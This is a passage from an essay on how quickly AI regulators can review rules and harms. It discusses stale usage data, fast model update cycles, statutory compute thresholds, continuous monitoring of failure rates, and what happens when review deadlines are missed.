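However, the data would always be somewhat out of date. If use doubles every six months and the figures are three months old, the true count is already about 28,000, and the regulator should cut the rate by nearly two-thirds. Where possible, changes to the limits should also depend on data from decoy servers, bank records and surveys, which the developers don't control.

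### Whether any review can keep up

Suppose an agency needs three months to collect data on a model, two to analyse them and seven to change a rule. By the time it finishes, a developer that replaces its model every four months is launching its fourth. Ball also reports that developers update the weights of their models almost every week, so a review of one fixed model may describe a version that no longer exists.

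Weitzman notes that if a government could adjust its orders continuously, the choice between a price and a quantity would hardly matter. Losses occur because companies must follow an order until someone revises it, so the parts of a rule that become obsolete fastest need the fastest review. A legislature could set an acceptable number of deaths and return to it every five years, because a new model doesn't make that limit obsolete. A compute threshold or a set of test questions can become obsolete within months, so the legislature should leave those to an agency that can change them quickly. California instead wrote its compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP into statute.

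A rule can also stay useful for longer if it doesn't depend on identifying a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities they have found in their systems, and again before any decision likely to increase those abilities greatly. Nobody would then have to argue whether a weekly update counted as a new model.

How quickly a regulator can review a harm also depends on how common the harm is. At a billion requests a day, a failure rate of one in 100,000 produces more than 400 failures an hour, so a regulator with automatic access to the data could notice a doubling the same morning. Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to build tools for this continuous checking. Break-ins take longer to come to light. The 83 days between OpenAI's Medicare breach and its email to the Australian agency would be more than two-thirds of the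 time in service of a model used for four months. For a catastrophe, a clean record proves so little that no review of past harm could be fast enough. The regulator would have to review the evidence before each major step, such as a new training run or the first use of a model for research, and the company would have to wait for that review.

Any deadline for review needs a rule for what happens if the agency misses it. Under the Clean Air Act, the old standard stays in force, which for AI would mean enforcing tests designed for earlier models. A law could instead make a company's permission to use a model lapse unless the agency renewed it every six months. Companies would then have a reason to supply their data promptly, but they would also lose permission if the agency missed the deadline because it was short of staff or, like EPA with the PM2.5 designations, was reluctant to act.
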